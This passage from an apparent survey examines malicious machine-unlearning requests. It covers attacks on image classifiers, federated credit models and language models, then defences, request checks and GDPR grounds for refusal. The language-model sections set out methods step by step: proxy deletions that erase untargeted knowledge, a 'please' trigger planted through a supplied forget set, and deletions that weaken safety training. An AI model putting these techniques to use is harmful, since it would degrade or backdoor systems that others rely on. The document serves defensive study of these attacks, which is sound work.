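Standard ways of improving confidence estimates did not prevent the damage. When several networks were averaged, the error on CIFAR-10 still rose from 0.115 to 0.287. With temperature scaling, which rescales a model's scores to make its confidence more accurate, it rose from 0.138 to 0.242. The attack also remained effective against adversarial training and a related defence against poisoning. Among examples whose predicted labels had not changed, it distorted confidence much more than the 2023 attack on labels did.

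### Errors on chosen inputs

An attacker may want the model to misclassify only one input, such as a particular road sign. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with requests that look like corrections. The attacker asks the owner to remove supposed noise or private details from training images, and the edits change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. As in the one-shot deletion attacks, the loss is the amount by which the attacker's chosen label scores below the highest-scoring other label.

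The researchers tried to make CIFAR-10 models classify pictures of birds as dogs. When they altered 6% of the training images, the attack succeeded 76% to 87% of the time under three approximate methods. Under SISA with five shards, altering 6% of the images in three shards gave a success rate of 75%, and altering 10% gave 97.5%. SISA offers little protection here because the owner retrains the shards on the altered images, much as in data poisoning.

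Larger attacks were less discreet. These are the results for first-order unlearning on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish:

| Training images altered | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 65.0% | 88.6% |
| 6% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| 8% | 97.5% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 79.1% |

An attacker who accepted a success rate of 77.5% might go unnoticed, but near-certain success lowered accuracy by around ten points.

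The researchers also proposed a defence. After carrying out the requests, the owner compares the training gradients of records in each class and unlearns the outliers. This reduced attack success to 5% or less in every test. On Dogfish it also lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 82.7% when the attacker had altered 4% of the images, so the defence reduced overall accuracy more than the attack did. Under SISA, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.2%.

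### Attacks from inside federated learning

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own records and sends the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers banks that build a credit-rating model this way. One bank sends malicious unlearning requests so that the model gives a rival's customer a low rating.

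The attacker first looks for records in its own data that support the correct prediction for the target. It does this with an influence function, which estimates how the loss on a target $z_t$ would change if a training record $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$I(z, z_t) = -\nabla L(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

A strongly negative value means the record helps the model predict the target correctly. The attacker picks the most helpful records that share a label and moves their features towards the target's. The attacker then asks the server to unlearn the altered features, so the model loses information about the target as well.

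In the main experiments, two malicious clients sent deletion requests covering 0.3% of training records. The table shows averages over two federated unlearning methods and four ways of combining updates. The last column shows attack success with the researchers' own defence in place.

| Dataset | Attack success | Target errors from ordinary unlearning | Accuracy without unlearning | Accuracy after attack | Attack success with defence |
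|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 91.2% | 7.5% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 35% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 83.7% | 0.6% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 4.4% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 58% |

This is the best evidence that a targeted attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. But the attack's success rate was much lower on real credit records, at 55%, and it fell to 48.7% on MNIST when clients held different mixes of data. The main experiments also let the attacker move a record's features all the way to the target's, so an altered record could become a copy of the target. When Chen and colleagues limited the change to 60% of that distance, the success rate fell to between 60% and 90%.

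The researchers observed that malicious clients send larger updates in the early rounds of training. In their defence, the server flags unusually large updates and multiplies them by a small number, 0.1 in the strongest version. This is quick to compute and worked better than adversarial training, which left attack success at about 65%. But the paper describes flagging every update above the upper quartile, which, taken literally, would shrink about a quarter of updates even when every client is honest. The researchers also did not test an attacker who deliberately keeps updates small.

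### What the owner would have to measure

To notice a fairness attack, the owner needs each group's error rates, measured separately for people whose correct answer is "yes" and people whose correct answer is "no". This takes little computing but requires enough test records labelled with each person's group. Suppose a model predicts "yes" for 90% of people who should get it and 10% of those who shouldn't. To distinguish a five-point difference between two groups from chance, with a margin of two standard errors, the owner needs about 290 people for each combination of group and correct answer, or about 1,150 in total. One of the datasets above has only 649 students. The number needed grows quickly if the owner also checks combinations such as race and gender.

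Testing resistance to altered images takes more computing than an ordinary accuracy test. Zhao and colleagues designed each alteration in 7 steps with one standard method and 30 with another. Each step runs the network forwards and then backwards, which takes roughly as long as three forward runs. Testing 10,000 images would therefore take the equivalent of about 220,000 forward runs with the first method and 910,000 with the second, compared with 10,000 for an ordinary accuracy test. Training on 50,000 images for 20 passes takes the equivalent of about three million. Running the robustness tests after every deletion would thus add roughly 7% or 30% of the computing used for training each time, and could cancel much of the saving from fast unlearning.

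Even when an unlearned model is certified as statistically close to a retrained one, the two can respond differently to slightly altered inputs. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) examines this difference. According to *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026), standard benchmarks measure forgetting and general performance, but not whether a model has started to assign members of a forgotten group to a related group that it should have kept intact.

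Calibration error takes little extra work to measure, because an ordinary accuracy test already produces the confidence scores. But it is an average, so damage to a few people may barely change it. The owner could find errors on individual inputs by running the old and new models on the same examples and inspecting every changed answer. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) proposes measures of damage near the boundaries between classes, where small changes to a model are most likely to change its answers. These checks can still miss a target that isn't among the owner's test examples. In federated learning, the server doesn't hold the clients' data, so each bank would have to run every updated model on its own customers' data and look for changed ratings.

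## Attacks on language models

Deletion requests to a language model's owner usually name a person, a book or a fact, while requests about an image classifier identify particular training records. OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks people for the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses, links to the chats, proof of identity and reasons for removal, but doesn't ask them to identify any training document.

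In any case, the training data would be a poor guide to what a model has learned about a person. The model may have learned nothing from some of the documents that mention the person, and it may have inferred facts that none of them states. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore conclude that the owner has to examine the model itself. They also cite the French regulator's view that owners generally cannot yet identify a particular person within a model.

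Most unlearning methods for language models need text that expresses the unwanted knowledge, which the owner must produce or accept from the requester. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of producing text about the same famous people, using NPO to unlearn each version. The model's knowledge of those people scored 0.678 beforehand and between 0.330 and 0.684 afterwards, depending on the text. Its knowledge of related subjects fell from 0.690 to between 0.404 and 0.679. The researchers warn that text from a requester is hard to audit because it may include other people's data or hidden material that damages the model. Some proposed systems avoid this risk by accepting only a name.

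A name can be dangerous too, because language models store their knowledge of different things in overlapping ways.

### Removing one thing to damage another

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers that it recalculates at every layer. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers, which define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, and the model represents far more concepts than that. Some of its representations therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

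If unlearning completely erased one entity's direction, another entity whose direction had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first would keep only $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ of its length. Real unlearning is much messier, but an update aimed at one entity can disturb another in the same way.

The Proxy Unlearning Attack (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) uses this overlap to damage the model's knowledge of a target by requesting the removal of other entities, called proxies. To find proxies, the attacker puts the names of many entities into the same set of questions and records the model's representation of each name at each layer. Averaging these representations over the questions gives a vector $h_e^{(l)}$ for entity $e$ at layer $l$.

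These raw vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so almost any two entities would look similar. The attacker corrects for this by "whitening" each layer and then takes the cosine:

$$\tilde h_e^{(l)} = \big(C^{(l)}\big)^{-1/2} h_e^{(l)}, \qquad \rho^{(l)}(a, b) = \cos\big(\tilde h_a^{(l)}, \tilde h_b^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $C^{(l)}$ is the covariance matrix of all the entities' vectors at that layer. Two entities count as overlapping if $\rho^{(l)}$ is at least 0.9 in one or more layers. The attacker discards pairs that overlap in only one or two layers, since this may be a coincidence. The attacker also discards pairs that overlap in too many layers, because such proxies tend to overlap with almost everything and removing them would damage the whole model. The attacker then requests deletion of the remaining proxies that are most similar to the target.

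A reviewer would have little reason to connect these requests with the target. Across about 10,000 overlapping pairs, the two names had an average spelling similarity of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity of meaning was higher, at 0.657, but Li, Zhu and colleagues give no figure for random pairs, so it is unclear how many of these requests a check for related meanings would catch.

### How much damage the proxies do

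The researchers attacked the language models LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The targets were general subjects, medical terms and terms for social groups that the models already had knowledge of. The attacker could read the model's internals and choose proxies from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers made each model unlearn the proxies by gradient ascent or NPO, then asked it what each entity was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated with. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

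The table shows the average fall in these scores, compared with the fall after the same number of random removals. "Retained" means unrelated entities that the attacker neither asked to delete nor targeted.

| Model | Target, chosen proxies | Target, random proxies | Retained, chosen proxies | Retained, random proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.420 | 0.042 | 0.097 | 0.005 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.242 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
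| Both | 0.331 | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.027 |

The largest fall, from 0.850 to 0.281, was for social groups on LLaMA with gradient ascent. In eight of the twelve combinations of model, subject and method, the unnamed targets lost more than the entities the attacker had asked the owner to remove. This may be because each target overlaps with several proxies, so many of the updates affect it. Some of the damaged answers were still fluent. One attacked model described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film and death as a video game.

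Li, Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of retained knowledge to the unlearning methods rather than the attack. Their results for LLaMA suggest otherwise, because the same methods did almost no harm to retained knowledge when the proxies were random. For general subjects under gradient ascent, retained knowledge fell by 0.172 with chosen proxies, half as much as knowledge of the targets did. An owner who tested general knowledge might well notice the drop.

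The comparison with random proxies matches the number of removals but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so some of the difference could come from the random proxies being harder to unlearn. The evidence that shared knowledge causes the damage is mixed. In a sample of 30 target–proxy pairs, the representations of the bare names had a similarity of 0.9996, which seems too high to reflect shared knowledge alone. When the names appeared in questions, the similarity was 0.263, compared with about 0.130 between targets and retained entities. The overlap helps predict which targets the attack will damage, though its cause is uncertain.

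On Qwen, the unlearning was weak. The average score for the requested entities fell only from 0.824 to 0.659, so an owner who checked would probably unlearn further. In a test on LLaMA with social groups, the score for the requested entities fell by 0.033 after one pass of gradient ascent and by 0.800 after eight. The score for the targets fell by 0.066 after one pass and by 0.855 after eight. An owner can't protect the targets just by unlearning more gently, because the requested knowledge then survives too.

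### What an outsider would need

An attacker who can't read a model's internals can measure overlap on a related model instead. With Qwen-2.5-3B as the substitute, the attack on Qwen-2.5-7B lowered target scores by an average of 0.123, about half the drop with full access. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the substitute, the drop was 0.221, nearly as much as with full access. Both substitutes came from the same family as the target model, and the researchers did not test substitutes from other families. If a company keeps all its models private, an attacker may have no substitute from the same family.

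The attack needs few requests per target. For social groups on LLaMA, the fall grew from 0.117 with one proxy to 0.417 with sixteen. On Qwen it stayed between 0.117 and 0.133, so extra proxies hardly helped. Having more proxies to choose from mainly gives the attacker more possible targets. On LLaMA, an attacker could find proxies for 273 medical terms among 10,000 removable entities and for 1,069 among 100,000.

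### Restoring the target without restoring the request

Li, Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence, which leaves the unlearning method unchanged and adds a step before and after it. Before unlearning, the owner measures the overlap between the requested entities and a list of protected ones, and flags every protected entity at risk. Afterwards, the owner trains the model further to restore the flagged entities, minimising

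$$\lambda_V L_V + \lambda_R L_R - \lambda_U L_U + \lambda_{\text{dec}} L_{\text{dec}}.$$

$L_V$, $L_R$ and $L_U$ are the ordinary training losses on the flagged, retained and requested entities. The minus sign keeps the requested entities suppressed. $L_{\text{dec}}$ penalises overlap between the flagged and requested entities' representations, and each $\lambda$ weights its term.

Relearning the flagged entities could still bring the requested ones back. Let $g_V$ and $g_U$ be the gradients of $L_V$ and $L_U$. The owner replaces $g_V$ with

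$$g_V - \max\left(0, \frac{\langle g_V, g_U \rangle}{\|g_U\|^2}\right) g_U,$$

which removes the part of the update that would restore both. If $g_V = (1, 1)$ and $g_U = (1, 0)$, for example, the owner uses $(0, 1)$.

These are the average scores over the three subjects and two unlearning methods:

| Model | Entities | Before the request | After the attack | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
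| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Target | 0.841 | 0.421 | 0.778 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Requested | 0.809 | 0.401 | 0.562 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Retained | 0.749 | 0.652 | 0.654 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Target | 0.888 | 0.647 | 0.805 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Requested | 0.824 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Retained | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.684 |

On LLaMA, the defence restored about 85% of the lost knowledge of the targets but reversed about 39% of the requested forgetting. It reversed more than half in the worst case, which was general subjects with NPO. This is a serious drawback if the owner must legally carry out the request. On Qwen, the defence restored about two-thirds of the lost knowledge and reversed only about 7% of the requested forgetting, although there was less forgetting to reverse.

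The parts of the defence that suppress the requested entities help keep those entities' scores down. In a smaller test on social groups, retraining LLaMA on the flagged entities without them raised the score for the targets to 0.883, but also raised the score for the requested entities to 0.583. The full defence gave 0.800 for the targets and 0.367 for the requested entities.

The researchers argue that owners need to measure overlap beforehand, because looking for wrong answers afterwards misses too much. When they asked the damaged model to define each flagged target, 25% to 35% of the targets showed no clear damage, depending on the subject. When they asked all three questions, 5% to 18% showed none. But a target can be at risk without being damaged, so some of these may not have been misses.

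The test also made the defence's task easier because the protected list already contained every target. A real owner would have to guess what attackers might want to damage, and anything left off the list would get no special protection.

### Making ordinary words trigger forgetting

The attack can be simpler if the requester supplies the text to be forgotten. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that made models act as if they had lost much of their knowledge whenever a question contained the word "please".

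The attack works because many unlearning methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that Łucki and colleagues found this tendency in existing methods. The model learns to respond as if it knows nothing when the unwanted subject appears, which can also affect its answers about everything else in the same question. For example, a model that has unlearned an invented book called *Watermelon on the Moon* may also fail on the Eiffel Tower when asked about both in one question.

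Ordinary words can become part of this signal. In gradient ascent, the owner lowers

$$\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. For a sentence that begins "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon*", this includes making "Watermelon" less likely after "The author of". The model is thus learning to react to three harmless words. The more often a harmless word appears in the forget set, the stronger this association can become.

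The attacker rewords about a third of the questions in the forget set to include "please". In the main tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B first learned facts about fictional authors, then unlearned 10% of them. The tests used three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain term, and training the model to reply "I don't know". The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's replies to questions it should still be able to answer.

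| Model and method | No "please", honest request | No "please", attack | "Please", honest request | "Please", attack | "Please", attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient ascent | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA, "I don't know" | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
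| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

An owner whose test questions never included the word "please" would notice almost no damage. But the attack is not completely reliable. When LLaMA unlearned 5% of the data by gradient ascent, the average score under attack was 0.236 with a standard deviation of 0.270 over five runs, so the damage must have been much smaller in some runs than in others. The attack was also weaker on text about real celebrities, where the trigger was "then" and scores on questions containing it fell by 15% to 51%.

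The researchers' defence adds a term to the unlearning loss:

$$\eta\, E\big[\ell(y \mid x_f \oplus x_r)\big].$$

This defense joins a prompt from the forget set, $x_f$, to an ordinary prompt, $x_r$, and trains the model, with weight $\eta$, to give the ordinary prompt's correct answer, $y$. The model learns not to let the attacker's chosen word affect its answers to unrelated questions, and the owner doesn't need to know which word it is. The defense almost completely removed the attack's effect on LLaMA but only partly removed it on Mistral. Under NPO, it also lowered Mistral's score on questions without "please" from 0.584 to 0.438.

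Two defences borrowed from work on data poisoning did worse on LLaMA. Discarding the forget-set examples with the highest loss left the average "please" score across the three methods at 0.336, because the reworded questions look normal. Training the model further on clean data raised the average to 0.537 but also restored much of the unlearned information.

### Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

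Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and readers can often catch a wrong answer by checking those steps. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to choose deletions that would make a model give a wrong answer with steps that seem to support it.

The attacker first writes false reasoning and a false answer for each target question. Let $J$ be the log-probability that the model gives to this text. Because a long chain of reasoning spreads the attacker's influence over many words, $J$ also includes a bonus for a few influential ones, such as "excellent" when the attacker wants a bad film review to seem good. The attacker then scores each training record $z_i$ by

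$$a_i = \Big\langle \sum_{\text{targets}} \nabla J, \; \nabla \ell(z_i) \Big\rangle.$$

If the owner uses gradient ascent, a positive score means unlearning the record should make the false text more likely. The attacker requests deletion of the highest-scoring records. This method takes much less computation than the 2023 attack's search, which is impractical for a large language model because it uses second-order updates.

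The main test used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the reasoning consistent with that answer. Deleting 1% to 5% of the training data worked better when attackers chose the records than when the records were random. Attacks worked better still when attackers could add 20 words or word pieces of their choice to each record before submitting it. In one test with 5% of the data, attacks with these additions succeeded three times as often as attacks with random ones.

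The attack also transferred between models, even though the attacker had chosen the records from a different dataset of Twitter messages. The owner was therefore unlearning data that the model had never seen, which can be harmful in itself. The reported transfer rates between two of the models, 0.85 and 0.94, are relative to the highest rate in the experiment, so they are not the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

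This is fairly narrow evidence about reasoning, because sorting reviews into two classes takes little reasoning and the researchers used only 20 target examples. They also measured success only on those targets, so the results don't show whether the model still worked normally on other reviews.

A variation on the attack damaged the model's reasoning but not its final answers. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reasoning quality fell by 40% when the attacker deleted 2% of the data and by 70% when the attacker deleted 10%, while the final answers scored at least as well as before. This could harm people who rely on the explanation, such as students or auditors, but they would be more likely to notice the damage.

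### How close the tests are to real services

The models attacked in these experiments are widely available but small by the standards of 2026, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The results are most relevant to organisations that run small open models themselves. Song, Kim and colleagues came closer to a commercial system in *Refusal Is Not an Option* (USENIX Security 2025). They found that seemingly legitimate unlearning requests can weaken the safety training of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

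The unlearning methods are less representative of real-world practice than the models are. Gradient ascent and NPO are standard in research, but Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, says in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that companies respond to erasure requests by deleting the source data and leaving it out of future training. Kota considers unlearning too unreliable and too hard to verify for legal compliance. OpenAI says that a successful request stops personal data from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but does not say whether it changes the model or filters its output.

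## Checking requests before carrying them out

Before unlearning anything, an owner can check whether the data in a request were in the training set. If they weren't, there is nothing to unlearn, and the request is either a mistake or an attack. Liu and colleagues note that this check often catches malicious requests easily. It can't catch an attacker who planted records before training, because those records are in the training set. How well it works against forged requests depends on how closely the owner requires the data to match the training records.

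The strictest check compares cryptographic hashes. The owner stores a hash of every training record and can then discard the records. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, so an altered copy fails the check. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* treats this as a serious obstacle for earlier attacks. But the check would also reject many honest people, such as someone who has only a compressed copy of their photograph, perhaps saved from a messaging app. To serve these people, the owner has to accept copies that are similar but not identical.

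### How well similarity checks work

Huang and colleagues tested six similarity checks on requests to unlearn 100 CIFAR-10 images. Four compare image hashes, which, unlike cryptographic hashes, are similar for similar pictures. A fifth uses LPIPS, a neural network method that estimates how alike two images look to people. The sixth compares pixels directly, so the model's owner must keep the images. Under each check, the owner rejects an image whose distance from the stored data exceeds a threshold. To imitate the variation expected in honest requests, the researchers saved the original images as JPEG files at quality settings of 20, 50 and 80 (people commonly use 70 to 80).

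A low threshold catches more forgeries but also rejects more honest copies. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of forgeries caught against the share of honest copies wrongly rejected, for every possible threshold. Leaving ties aside, the area under the curve (AUC) is

$$\text{AUC} = P(d_{\text{forged}} > d_{\text{honest}}),$$

the probability that a random forgery is further from the stored data than a random honest copy. If two honest copies are at distances 2 and 4 and two forgeries are at 3 and 5, the forgery is further away in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

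The researchers tested forgeries with no limit on the changes to each image, and others with only small changes. The ranges below cover the three JPEG settings:

| Check | AUC, unrestricted forgeries | AUC, small changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Average hash | 0.84–0.96 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Perceptual hash | 0.94–0.99 | 0.13–0.43 |
| Difference hash | 0.92–0.99 | 0.07–0.31 |
| Wavelet hash | 0.80–0.93 | 0.18–0.37 |
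| LPIPS | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixel distance | 0.87–1.00 | 0.00 |

All six checks worked fairly well on forgeries with no limit on the size of the changes, but failed when the changes were kept small. The limit weakened the attack only slightly, reducing the loss of accuracy on retained data from 92.8 to 84.1 percentage points.

An AUC below 0.5 means forgeries tend to be closer to the originals than honest copies are. JPEG compression discards detail throughout an image, regardless of how that detail affects the model. The attacker changes the pixels in the direction that does the most damage during unlearning, so a much smaller change is enough. A threshold loose enough to accept honest copies therefore also accepts the forgeries.

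Because the AUC is 0.00, an owner could in principle reverse the rule and reject copies that are suspiciously close but not identical. The reversed rule probably wouldn't work for long, because attackers who knew about it could add harmless noise to their images until the distance looked normal.

### Unlearning the stored copy

Small changes to an image don't help the attacker if the owner has kept the training images and uses the look-up protocol that Huang and colleagues propose. The owner finds the stored image most similar to the submitted one and unlearns the stored image instead. If a forgery closely resembles its original, the owner unlearns the original, so the attacker's alterations don't affect the model. The owner also unlearns the correct image when an honest person submits a compressed copy.

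However, a search for the most similar training image always returns one, even if the submitted picture was never in the training data. Without a limit on distance, the owner could unlearn a stranger's photograph by mistake. An attacker could also cause this deliberately by submitting pictures that resemble a victim's. The owner still needs a distance threshold and some evidence that the matching record concerns the requester. The threshold can be fairly loose because it no longer has to keep out altered copies.

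The protocol prevents attacks that rely on forged content, but not those that rely on choosing harmful genuine records. Huang and colleagues drew sets of genuine records at random, and even the most damaging of these would pass the check. Records that an attacker planted earlier also pass, because the owner finds an exact match in storage.

### When the request is only a name

When someone requests that a language model forget a person, there is usually no single stored record to look up. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li and colleagues, April 2026) proposes MAGE, a system that plays a similar role. The requester gives only a name, or a short description if the name is ambiguous, and MAGE builds the forget set by questioning the model.

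MAGE first asks the model for facts about the person $N$ times, with $N = 10$ in the experiments. It extracts the names, dates and works from the replies and gives each item $v$ the score

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of replies that mention } v}{N}.$$

In tests on real celebrities, MAGE kept items with a score of at least 0.2. It then asked how each item related to the celebrity and scored the answers in the same way, producing a network of linked facts. MAGE follows random paths through this network, favouring strong links, and turns each link into a question whose answer is the celebrity's name, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. It also writes questions about related people, such as Ed Sheeran, which the owner can use to protect knowledge that should remain.

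The requester doesn't write the questions, so they can't fill them with a trigger word such as "please". The Proxy Unlearning Attack would still work in principle because it needs only names, so requests would still need to be screened for overlap between entities. Li and colleagues tested whether attacks could recover what the model had unlearned, but not whether malicious requests could abuse MAGE.

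Even an honest request can do considerable damage. In NPO runs without protective questions, MAGE's forget set damaged knowledge of related subjects more than the other three sets tested, leaving a score of 0.404. The score on a general trivia test also fell, from 0.406 to 0.166. In runs that combined gradient ascent with further training on retained examples, MAGE's protective questions left the score for related subjects at 0.584, slightly better than the 0.564 with Wikipedia text.

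The system can also miss things the model knows. For one invented author, it recovered the birthplace, birth year, a literary prize and several books, but not the author's gender or the parents' jobs. Results barely changed when the share of correct statements in the forget set ranged from 0% to 100%, possibly because the false statements came from the model itself and so matched what it had learned. Building the network took an average of about 88 rounds of questioning per celebrity, or nearly 900 questions if each round repeats its question ten times.

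### Who may ask

The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have only "personal data concerning" themselves erased. In many experiments, attackers can request deletion of any records in the training set, but a real model owner can refuse to delete one person's data at another's request. To get other people's records deleted, an attacker would have to impersonate them, recruit them or act on their behalf.

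Article 12 of the GDPR lets a model's owner ask for more information when they have reasonable doubts about a requester's identity. This makes impersonation harder and could expose fake accounts like those in the attack on graph neural networks, because they don't belong to real people. It does not stop a real person who planted records under their own name.

Identity checks alone don't stop a middleman who turns a customer's "Delete" into a "Modify", as in Zhao and colleagues' sequential attack. The owner could ask the customer to confirm the exact request through a separate channel. A digital signature from the customer would also work, because any change to the request would make the signature invalid.

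### Whether the owner may refuse

Suppose a requester proves their identity and asks for the deletion of their own genuine data, but a test indicates that unlearning it would damage the model. If one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 applies, no general exception lets the model's owner refuse because of the predicted damage.

A narrower exception lets an owner keep data needed for scientific research if erasure would probably "render impossible or seriously impair" that research. Others cover freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health and legal claims. If a person bases the request on a general objection to the processing, the owner can argue that it has "overriding legitimate grounds" to continue. A hospital might argue this if a deletion would make its diagnostic model unsafe for other patients, though the argument would be weaker if the hospital could avoid the damage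 by retraining.

Article 12 also lets an owner refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, or charge a reasonable fee for them, but the owner must prove that a request is one. The ICO's *When can we refuse to comply with a request?*, the UK data regulator's guidance on requests to see personal data, explains that "manifestly" means the request must be obviously or clearly unfounded or excessive. Article 12 gives repetition as its main example of excess. This example doesn't fit a collective attack well, because a thousand people can coordinate their requests while each making only one.

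The requester's intent may be a better argument. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that even a first request can be excessive if the owner proves that the person made it with abusive intent. The case concerned a request to see data, but the court was interpreting Article 12(5), which also applies to erasure. An owner could therefore reasonably make the same argument about a malicious deletion request.

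According to HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive?*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, intent matters more than the number of requests, and relevant evidence includes how soon the request came after the person provided the data. An attacker who uploads hundreds of strange images and asks for their deletion just after training might therefore look suspicious, but one who chose photographs of their own whose deletion would harm the model would leave little evidence of intent. The damage doesn't by itself prove intent, because a sincere person could have made the same request.

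The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would make some refusals easier. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification* (2025), owners could refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and would need to establish the abuse only to a "reasonable level". This change also applies to access rather than erasure. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come.

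### Limits per person

An owner who can't identify malicious requests could limit how many records each person may delete. For personal data, a fixed limit would conflict with the GDPR, since someone with a valid claim to have 500 photographs erased can insist on all 500. A limit is more realistic for data the GDPR doesn't cover, or if exceeding it only triggers closer inspection.

In Cianfarani and Cohen's simple learning problem, a deletion does harm only when it removes the last record of a group. Suppose the two smallest groups have five records each and each makes up 20% of the population. A limit of four deletions prevents a single attacker from doing any harm, but a limit of five lets the attacker remove one group and raise the model's error by 10 percentage points. Two attackers with a limit of five each can remove both groups and raise the error by 20 points. A limit per person therefore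 works only if the owner can stop attackers from using several accounts or recruiting others.

A low limit also fails against forged requests, since Huang and colleagues' white-box attack worked with just ten images. With genuine images, a low limit can increase the damage. In their random draws, the worst set of ten images caused far more errors than the worst set of 100. An owner who allows ten images per request and unlearns each request separately would be using gradient ascent where it is least stable.

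A monthly limit delays the damage from a sequential attacker and gives the owner more time to notice it, but it doesn't reduce the eventual damage if the attacker is patient.

### Collecting requests into batches

Combining requests from many people can dilute an attacker's influence, but it is not a dependable defence. If the owner takes one step along the average gradient of 100 images, an attacker's ten images supply only a tenth of the terms in that average. However, the backdoor that Liu, Wang and colleagues created without planting data still usually worked when ordinary users had requested most of the deletions.

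Batching also deprives sequential attackers of feedback. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes a requester who changes $r$ records at a time and can base each choice on at most $p$ published models. An owner who collects requests for a month before updating the model increases $r$ and gives the requester fewer models to learn from. The middleman in Zhao and colleagues' attack could still alter every request in the batch, but couldn't see the effect of one alteration before choosing the next.

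How much batching helps depends on the unlearning method. With full retraining, Cianfarani and Cohen's theorem implies that an ideal attacker who knows the whole training set loses nothing when the owner withholds intermediate models. With approximate unlearning, batching also helps by reducing the number of updates. If each update removed 3% of the model's remaining usefulness, as in Ren and colleagues' hypothetical example, twelve monthly updates would leave about 69% of it, while 365 daily updates would leave almost nothing. This comparison overstates the benefit of batching, because a large batch will often do more damage than a single request.

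Under Article 12 of the GDPR, an owner must tell the requester, without undue delay and within one month, what it has done about the request. It can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must explain why. Checking requests in monthly batches therefore seems feasible, but a routine three-month cycle would be harder to justify.

### Trial runs on a copy

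A model's owner can carry out the requests on a copy of the model, test the copy and release it only if it passes. The attack studies did not include this defence, but their accuracy figures indicate what it would catch. A simple accuracy test would catch Huang and colleagues' forged images and the condensed images that reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to chance. It would miss most attacks that target a single photograph, and it would catch a trigger word only if the test questions included it.

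A sequential attacker can also keep each change small enough to pass the check. If the owner compares each new model with the previous one and accepts a loss of one percentage point, accuracy could fall by twelve points over twelve updates. Comparing every version with the original model prevents this, although losses from honest requests then count towards the same limit.

When a batch fails the test, the owner may want to find the request responsible. They could unlearn half of the batch from a fresh copy of the model, see whether the damage recurs, and keep dividing the harmful half. For one bad request among 1,000, this takes about ten rounds. But sometimes no single request causes the damage. In Cianfarani and Cohen's learning problem, deleting records from a group of five does damage only if all five are deleted.

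When a trial fails, changing the unlearning method is often more useful than refusing the request. If gradient ascent ruins the copy, the owner can still honour every request by retraining without the data to be deleted. Retraining would avoid the damage from the condensed images, for example, but not the damage from camouflaged poisoning or from a group that has deleted too much valuable data.

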